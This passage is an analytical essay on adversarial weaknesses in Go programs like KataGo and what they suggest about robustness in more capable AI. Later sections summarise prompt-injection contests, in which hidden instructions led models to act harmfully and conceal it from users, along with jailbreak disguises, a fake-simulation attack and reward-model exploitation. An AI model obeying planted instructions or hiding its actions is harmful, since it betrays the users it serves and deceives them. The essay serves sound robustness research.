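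Tseng and colleagues turned that further claim into a separate standard, which they call human robustness. They imagine an observer who knows everything about the game and chooses which of the program's decisions to hand over to a person of ordinary skill, but gives the person no advice. The program fails if the person would then consistently and deliberately achieve a much better result, which in Go means winning a game that the program would have lost.

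The standard doesn't count a right move that a person picks by luck. It also doesn't count a beginner who captures stones that were already dead and happens to remove the ones an attacker needed, because the same player would stop doing this after learning that the capture was unnecessary. The standard applies only to a stated set of opponents because a sufficiently contrived opponent could make any program fail, for example by resigning whenever it detected that a human had taken over.

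None of the programs that Tseng and colleagues attacked met even the weakest version of this standard. Tseng and colleagues estimate that an amateur would choose correctly "virtually 100% of the time". The amateur could capture the small group inside the ring or, against the gift attack, keep the two stones.

Being handed the decision is a hint, though. A chess player looks harder at a diagram captioned "White to play and win" than during a game, and a person who takes over from KataGo at move 180 would likewise suspect that something was wrong. This probably matters little for rings, because a player who looks at the group can easily see the danger. It matters more for subtle mistakes, and for comparing the programs fairly with people, who also miss things in games that they would solve at once as puzzles.

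### How champions go wrong

On 27 November 2006, Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, played the second game of a match in Bonn against the program Deep Fritz. He had a comfortable position with Black. On move 34 he offered to exchange queens, and Deep Fritz checkmated him by moving its queen next to his king. Almost any club player would have noticed the threat. Kramnik said he had planned the line well in advance, checked it repeatedly, and felt fine, and he couldn't explain the mistake.

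The Russian chess journalist Alexander Roshal suggested that Kramnik blundered because the mating pattern was unusual. White's queen gave mate with the support of a knight on a back-rank square where knights seldom stand in such attacks, so the pattern was not one that strong players recognise automatically. If Roshal was right, Kramnik's blunder and KataGo's mistakes with rings both involve rarely encountered arrangements.

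Taken literally, Tseng and colleagues' standard means Kramnik failed in this game. An observer could have handed his 34th move to an ordinary club player, who would almost certainly have avoided the mate. Since a champion can also make a single blunder of this kind, KataGo differs in that an opponent can make it repeat the blunder. Kramnik played thousands of other games without overlooking a mate in one, and he would have been looking for the same pattern if an opponent had set it up the next day. Pelrine, by contrast, beat JBXKata005 in 14 of 15 games using the same idea each time.

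Psychologists have also induced mistakes in strong players. Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet (2008), in *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones*, gave experts a chess position and asked them to find the quickest win. One solution was a famous five-move pattern called smothered mate, in which a knight mates a king hemmed in by its own pieces. The other was less familiar but took only three moves. The experts saw the smothered mate, said they were looking for something faster, and failed to find it. Recordings of their eye movements showed that they kept looking at the squares that mattered for the smothered mate.

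When the researchers used a nearly identical position in which the smothered mate didn't work, players of the same standard found the three-move mate. The experts therefore knew enough to find it, but their attention was on a familiar idea. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set. In a companion paper, *Inflexibility of Experts*, the same team estimated that the familiar solution lowered experts' performance to that of players about three standard deviations, or roughly 600 rating points, weaker. The effect was smaller in stronger players.

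Tree search can go wrong in a similar way when it spends nearly all its visits on familiar moves and almost none on a better one. In both cases, experience that usually saves time misdirects the search.

But the same kind of test points to a different cause for KataGo's mistakes with rings. When the researchers removed the distracting solution, the chess experts saw the better one, so their error lay in where they were looking. In the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, David Wu describes editing ring positions to break the ring while keeping the other features that mattered. KataGo then stopped misjudging them, so the network had been wrong about the ring itself. An expert who looks at the right squares for a few seconds sees the mate, whereas KataGo can search thousands of visits near the ring and misjudge almost every position it reaches. The consequences also differed.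 The chess experts still had a forced win, only two moves slower, while KataGo lost games that it had been winning easily.

Ashton Anderson, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used tablebases to find mistakes in a very large number of recorded chess games, in positions with no more than six pieces. They compared three possible predictors of a blunder: the player's rating, the time left on the clock, and the difficulty of the position. They measured difficulty simply, as the share of legal moves that would be blunders. Difficulty predicted mistakes far better than rating or time did. Even in grandmasters' games, the position was a better predictor of a blunder than the player's skill.

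That measure would not single out KataGo's errors. When a ring has one last chance to escape, most legal moves lose, so the position counts as difficult. But the same is true whenever any large group is in danger, and KataGo handles nearly all such positions well. The shape of the group predicts its mistake, though that shape doesn't make the problem any harder for a person. People make more mistakes as problems get harder by a general measure. KataGo also has trouble with hard problems, but the attacks exposed a class of easy ones that it gets wrong too.

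Anderson and colleagues found some positions that stronger players misplayed more often than weaker ones. A stronger player may follow a general rule to a natural move that is wrong in that position, while a weaker player who doesn't know the rule picks something else. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that a very early KataGo network resisted their adversary better than strong networks did. So people, too, have blind spots that grow with skill, but the known ones are narrow, and nobody has shown how to steer a whole game into them.

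### A champion frozen in time

All of this evidence compares a program that researchers attacked with people whom nobody has attacked in the same way. The adversary trained against a fixed copy of KataGo, which the team could query as often as it wanted. Suppose someone could play millions of games against a copy of a world champion, resetting its memory after each game, seeing which moves the copy was considering, and keeping whatever worked. They might well find a bizarre strategy that beat the champion nearly every time.

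A reader of the blog post on Go programs imagined someone querying a simulator of Magnus Carlsen millions of times and finding a way to beat it. The reader doubted that this person would really have beaten Carlsen. Morse makes the related point that anyone who hunted for Shin's mistakes would find some, and that KataGo is "just a Go player" in this respect.

Nobody can run the experiment, because a million three-hour games would take over 340 years and the champion would remember them. But the general claim behind the objection is almost certainly true, because almost any fixed player is highly exploitable. There is even some evidence that optimised inputs can influence people without their noticing. Tseng and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which images that researchers had altered very slightly to fool computer vision systems also shifted people's choices a little. A search through millions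 of games might find a comparable weakness in a champion, such as a tendency to reply carelessly to a certain rhythm of play.

The post's author accepts that Carlsen has weaknesses but doubts that a weak player could exploit them, because only another elite grandmaster could take advantage of any consistent flaw that people could understand. The author also argues that a person can't memorise millions of variations, so a computer's discovery has to be reduced to an idea the person can apply, as with any other coaching. Winning because two silly moves gave Carlsen a stroke would not count as beating him at chess.

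This reply fits the known facts better than the objection does. Novices beat KataGo's adversary, and amateurs avoid the error it exploits. Centuries of serious play have produced no comparable trick against a human master, even from opponents desperate to beat a champion. But those opponents had a few dozen games to study and perhaps a few to play, so they could not have run anything like the adversary's search. People also used KataGo for three years without discovering the cyclic attack on their own. The lack of a known trick against champions is therefore only moderate evidence that none exists.

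KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and the vision transformer were trained separately, but they all misjudge rings. If only KataGo did, the attack might just exploit a quirk of the kind anyone could find by studying one player for long enough. Since all four do, the weakness must come from something in how people build and train these programs. People share weaknesses too. The experts in the chess experiment were all distracted by the same smothered mate, and generations of Go professionals agreed that an early 3-3 invasion was bad until programs showed otherwise. But the programs' shared error is more serious, because it loses the game, while the professionals' error about the corner lost them perhaps a point or two.

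Learning from defeat is a more important difference. The objection involves resetting the champion's memory after each game, which removes one of the things that make people hard to exploit. Shin, for example, lost the first game of his match after a single strange move upset his plans, but two days later he had changed his approach and won. KataGo's network was the same in all three games. A professional who had lost a large ring of stones to Pelrine would surely watch for the same trap in the next game, and would recognise it in a different corner or around a differently shaped group. KataGo can learn from defeats through retraining, but this takes many games, and after nine rounds of attack and defence it still lost to new versions of the same idea.

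The programs people use are fixed between releases, so an attacker can practise against an unchanging copy. No one has a copy of Shin to practise on, and he also keeps learning. But developers choose to freeze their programs. A program that updated itself between games would be a harder target, though nobody has yet tested such a defence in Go.

Attacking a network trained to imitate a champion's moves would probably reveal the network's weaknesses rather than the champion's. Ju and colleagues trained a convolutional network only on human games, and it still misjudged rings, although the people it imitated would have seen the danger.

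## What do the games suggest about machines more capable than people in general?

People often picture a superintelligent machine, one more capable than people at nearly everything, as a human genius with more speed and a better memory. On this view, the machine would get right whatever an ordinary person gets right, and its few mistakes would be subtle. Experts might never think of its plans, but they could follow them once someone had explained them. *Cleverness isn't everything for a gaming artificial intelligence* (Heaven, 2016) quotes Fan Hui, who took much the same view of AlphaGo after losing five games to it. Fan said that people sometimes blunder badly because they are human, but "The program is not like this."

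KataGo's trouble with rings shows that this picture can fail, since a beginner would have saved the ring. But two board games alone can't show how a general-purpose machine would behave. That depends on which features of the games carry over.

### Predicting the result but not the moves

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued for a different picture, in which you can predict the result of a more capable agent's actions without predicting the actions themselves. In *Belief in Intelligence*, his 2008 essay on the website Read the Sequences, he asks what it means to believe that Kasparov plays better than a lesser grandmaster if you are too weak to tell their moves apart. You would guess the same next move for either player, the one that looked best to you, so your belief affects only your prediction of the result. Similarly, a passenger in a strange city can't predict which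 way a friend will turn at each junction, but can predict that they will reach the airport. To do so, the passenger has to know that the friend wants to get there, plans well enough and knows the roads.

In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016), posted during AlphaGo's third game against Lee Sedol, Yudkowsky suggested thinking of a very strong program as a time machine that checks the future and outputs a move that will lead to a win. No real program is that good, but a spectator can't say in advance where it will fall short. People could describe the habits of early chess programs in psychological terms, such as moving the queen too much. Yudkowsky thought that all they could say about a modern program's move was that it leads to a win. In his view, spectators who think such a program has made a mistake should conclude that they are wrong, just as they should doubt a pattern they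 think they have spotted in share prices.

Then AlphaGo lost the fourth game, and Yudkowsky added a note saying that the loss had at least partly invalidated the post. He now thought AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs", meaning that most of its stupid-looking moves were too clever for people to understand, but a few were actually stupid.

KataGo is a clearer counterexample, because it is much stronger than the 2016 AlphaGo and people could make it repeat its mistake. Yudkowsky considers a program flawed if anyone can predict a systematic difference between its moves and winning moves. Anyone who knew the cyclic attack could predict that the 2022 version of KataGo would leave its ring undefended until too late. Yudkowsky thought psychological descriptions of this kind had become useless, but in these positions, describing KataGo as overrating rings is a better way to predict its moves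 than assuming it plays whatever wins.

The evidence from chess supports his view better. He wrote that chess programs had left the buggy stage years earlier, and no amateur has since found a repeatable way to beat one at full strength. People can still recognize some fortresses that engines misjudge, but those errors seldom cost an engine the game.

Deferring to a stronger player is a good rule when nobody has arranged the position to mislead that player. If an amateur thinks ten of a program's moves over a hundred ordinary games are blunders, and one of them is, deferring to the program is right nine times out of ten. But when an opponent is carrying out the cyclic attack, an amateur who says the program should save its ring of stones is right almost every time. To apply the rule to a general-purpose machine, people would need to know whether someone had tampered with the information it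 was using.

People would also need to know the machine's goal. Spectators knew that AlphaGo was trying to win, but they took its slack moves for errors until they learned that its training ignored the margin of victory. If nobody knows what goal a machine has acquired in training, people can predict from Yudkowsky's argument only that the machine will achieve it, which does little to help them prepare for the outcome.

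### Can experts tell a good plan from a blunder?

Yudkowsky also concludes that people may fail to recognise a superior plan even when they see it in full. He imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in the eleventh century. They would dismiss it as a meaningless diagram because they know nothing of how pressure relates to heat. They might, however, see the point of cooling a house with evaporating water.

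Go experts misjudged AlphaGo in a similar way. At first, they thought move 37 was a mistake. In *alphago versus lee sedol*, an online discussion from 2016, a viewer of the first game recalls that Michael Redmond expected Lee to win comfortably and was surprised when Lee resigned. Experts also made the opposite mistake when they admired Lee's move 78, which had a refutation.

These arguments ended because Go has a final score. Each game produced a result within hours, under rules that everyone accepted. Analysts could play out a disputed position as often as they liked, and later check it with stronger programs, so they didn't have to trust AlphaGo's own estimate of its chances.

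Many plans outside games cannot be tested quickly or repeatedly, as moves in a game can. Suppose a machine recommends a pension reform that looks wrong to every economist who studies it. The effects may take thirty years to appear. The country can try the reform only once, and economists may never agree on what would have happened without it, or even on what counts as success. The recommendation could reflect an unfamiliar strength, like move 37, or a blind spot, like the undefended ring, and the experts would have no quick way to find out which.

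People could ask such machines for explanations, and the games give some reason to think this would help. Strong players could make sense of move 37 and AlphaZero's sacrifices afterwards, though not of the 549-move checkmate. A convincing explanation can also be wrong, as the first reactions to move 78 show. An explanation is most useful when people can check its claims one at a time.

Yudkowsky expects superhuman plans to be even harder to understand outside games. People know all the rules of Go but understand very little about the human brain, for example, so a machine could act on a brain in ways that nobody could foresee. He is probably right that ignorance of the rules makes people worse judges, but it also handicaps the machine. AlphaGo found its unusual moves with the help of an exact simulation of Go, in which it could play millions of games. Where nobody knows the rules, the machine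 has no such simulation and must learn by experiment, which often can go no faster than the process it is studying. The air conditioner, for example, came out of centuries of experiments with heat and gases, and a brilliant thinker in the eleventh century could not have designed one by thought alone.

### Does greater capability make a system harder to fool?

Adam Gleave and his colleagues at FAR AI draw a different lesson from Go: a very capable system is not necessarily robust, meaning reliable when someone is trying to make it fail. Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should have been an unusually easy case because the programs are far better than people and an attacker can only make legal moves. Go is also a contest by nature, so learning to resist attacks need not conflict with learning to play well. All three of their defences still failed, so they expect robustness to be even harder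 to achieve in open-ended uses.

One counterexample is enough to show that capability doesn't guarantee robustness, but it can't show whether more capable systems are usually more robust. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, including Gleave and Tseng, investigated that question in language models, the systems behind chatbots, in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024). They trained two families of models, each in several sizes, to classify texts. The models in one family, Pythia, ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, or weights. The researchers then searched for a short string of characters that would make a model misclassify a text when added to it.

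Among the Pythia models, the effect of size on vulnerability depended on the task. When the models judged whether film reviews were positive, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest and less than 20 per cent of the time against the largest. When they sorted spam from genuine email, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no difference when they compared the lengths of two words.

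Training the models on attacked examples helped much more reliably. On several tasks, five rounds of this training cut the attack's success rate from over 90 per cent to under 20, and larger models needed fewer examples. But the models had trained on attacks that put a string at the end of a text, and when the attacker put it at the beginning, even the largest models gained little from the training. KataGo had the same problem when attackers moved the ring or changed its shape.

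At any given model size, doubling both sides' computing favored the attacker. This advantage shrank as models grew, so Howe and colleagues think that large enough models, trained against attacks, might eventually take more computing to attack than to defend. This extrapolates well beyond the sizes they tested.

Other researchers have compared larger and smaller versions of similar systems. In *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues tried to make the Qwen2.5 language models answer harmful requests by disguising the requests with stock phrasings or adding a string of characters optimised against the particular model. *FLUKE* (2025) measured how badly changes in wording disrupted the Llama 3.1 models' answers to school maths questions. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested image-recognition models on altered pictures. In the table,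 lower figures are better.

| Systems | Test | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image models | Noise, masks and similar changes | Nearly 50% | Under 15% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 to 405 billion parameters | Misspelled questions | 10% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 to 405 billion parameters | Questions reworded with negation | 22% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 7 billion parameters | Stock disguises, up to ten tries | 99% | 94% |
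| Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 7 billion parameters | Optimised string, up to ten steps | 99% | 73% |

Size helped a great deal with altered pictures and misspelled words, which nobody had aimed at a particular model. It helped much less against deliberate attacks, and hardly at all with negation. Ehghaghi and colleagues also measured how much computing an attacker needed to succeed half the time. The optimised attack needed 20 times as much against the largest Qwen2.5 model as against the smallest, while the stock disguises needed only 2.8 times as much. Even the 20-fold increase overstates the larger model's resistance, because that model has about 14 times as many parameters and so each step of the attack takes about 14 times as much computing.

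These language models are all small or old by the standards of late 2026. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest against 13 models that were among the most advanced at the time. The 464 participants hid instructions in emails, web pages and computer code that a model was handling for a user. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the model carried out the harmful instruction and its reply gave the user no sign of it.

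Participants made about 272,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times. Their success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Within the Claude family, more capable models resisted better, with rates of 1.3, 1.0 and 0.5 per cent. But across all 13 models, scores on a test of difficult science questions were only weakly correlated with attackers' success rates (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). With so few models, higher scores could be associated with anything from much stronger resistance to somewhat weaker resistance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a developer's training methods matter more than a model's capability.

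Even the lowest rate is less reassuring than it looks, because an attacker can keep trying. Participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. But the contest showed them the whole conversation and told them exactly which action to aim for, and real attackers would seldom have that information.

Newer models are better at resisting human attackers, but attacks by people may no longer be the right test of their security. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues reported in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) that human attackers may be close to their limit, especially against Google's Gemini models. More capable AI attackers could still reliably make models follow planted instructions, including models that had done well in public tests. Similarly, people played against KataGo for years before a program found the cyclic attack.

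FAR AI's conclusion therefore holds beyond Go. More capable systems are often somewhat harder to fool, but the benefit is uneven, and someone who searches for a weakness can still find one.

### Could people use such weaknesses against a hostile machine?

After AlphaGo's defeat, Yudkowsky wrote of a "Kasparov Window", in which a machine is partly superhuman but still flawed enough for people to study and sometimes beat. He thought this window might be wider than he had supposed. An optimist could go further and hope that even a hostile superhuman machine would have a weakness like the ring, which people could use to stop it.

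The attack on KataGo needed conditions that a machine more capable than people in general might not allow. The researchers could query an unchanging copy, use thousands of GPU-days, and play millions of practice games in which losing had no consequences. In a real conflict, the first failed attempt might alert the machine or rule out another attempt. The rules of Go also kept KataGo from moving out of turn while Kellin Pelrine spent about a hundred moves surrounding a ring of stones. Yudkowsky himself expected the window for exploiting such flaws to matter only if machines could do little or nothing to improve themselves, since self-improving machines would presumably repair them.

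A machine's developers are best placed to find its weaknesses, because they can attack copies of it before anyone depends on the original. But they can't reproduce the outside world as exactly as a Go board, so an attack that works in their tests might fail outside them. Searching for weaknesses is therefore more promising as a way to test a machine before release than as a last defence against it.

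The same weaknesses also endanger the people who rely on these systems. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, the victims would have been ordinary users whose assistants obeyed a stranger's email and then hid that they had done so.

A weakness can also do harm without a human attacker. Developers often train one AI system to earn high scores from another, called a reward model, which rates its answers. If the reward model overrates certain bad answers, training will tend to produce more of them. Much like KataGo's attackers, the training process can make millions of attempts against a model that stays the same. A larger reward model isn't necessarily more robust. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Inserting sentences into a text fooled the larger ones more often, and the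 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust.

### Learning from human text

Language models might be closer to the human genius than Go programs are, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including people's explanations of their concepts. AlphaGo Zero learned only from its own games. A language model that has read about eyes and liberties can at least state the rule for saving a group, which KataGo's network has no way to output.

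However, learning from people doesn't guarantee that a system will share their judgement. A network trained only on human Go games also misjudged rings. One type of attack in the contest told the model that it was inside a simulation and presented a fake control panel. With slight changes of wording, this attack worked against nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. A human assistant who found such a message in an email would be unlikely to obey it. The models came from several companies, so the weakness probably comes from something their training has in common, as with the ring.

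### ARC-AGI-3

A 2026 test shows how quickly an apparent difference between people and machines can disappear. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a set of small puzzle games without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and has to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People could solve all the games, but in March 2026 the most advanced AI models scored below 1 per cent.

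The foundation argued that AI models reason well only where they know enough about a subject and where training can check their answers exactly, while human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge in this way. On that account, the low scores reflected a basic difference in how people and machines think.

By September the gap had mostly closed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent on the standard setup, where it can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. When it could also keep its hidden reasoning from one turn to the next, it scored 99.9 per cent. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100 per cent for its successor, GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released in November.

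With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels, so it did not win by trying everything. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient, because it thought a model might need far more exploration even when it solved a game. The model's notes were fairly easy to interpret. It recorded objects, rules and plans in a compact shorthand it made up for each game.

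These results are a reason not to treat any current failure as permanent. They don't show that the weaknesses in Go will disappear as easily, because nobody designs ARC-AGI-3 levels to defeat one particular model and then redesigns them when the model improves. A system could therefore score 100 per cent and still be vulnerable to an attack designed against it. ARC Prize also points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

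The difference between the two setups has no close human parallel, so a single score is a poorer guide to what a model can do than to what a person can do. The standard setup is a little like asking someone to play while forgetting everything except their notes.

### Mathematics and tasks without an answer key

Mathematics is a better test than puzzles of whether machines can contribute something new to a field that people have studied for centuries. But it resembles Go in that unfamiliar ideas can be checked. Mathematicians, or a program that checks proofs, can establish that an argument is valid even if nobody would have thought of it, and training can reward a model for arguments that pass.

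*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. ARC-AGI-3 is a reason not to assume that such a gap will last. But this one may be slower to close, because experts can't easily train a machine to make better plans when they can't agree on whether a plan worked, as with the pension reform. Success in games and mathematics could then lead people to trust a machine most in the tasks where it is weakest and they are least able to catch its mistakes.
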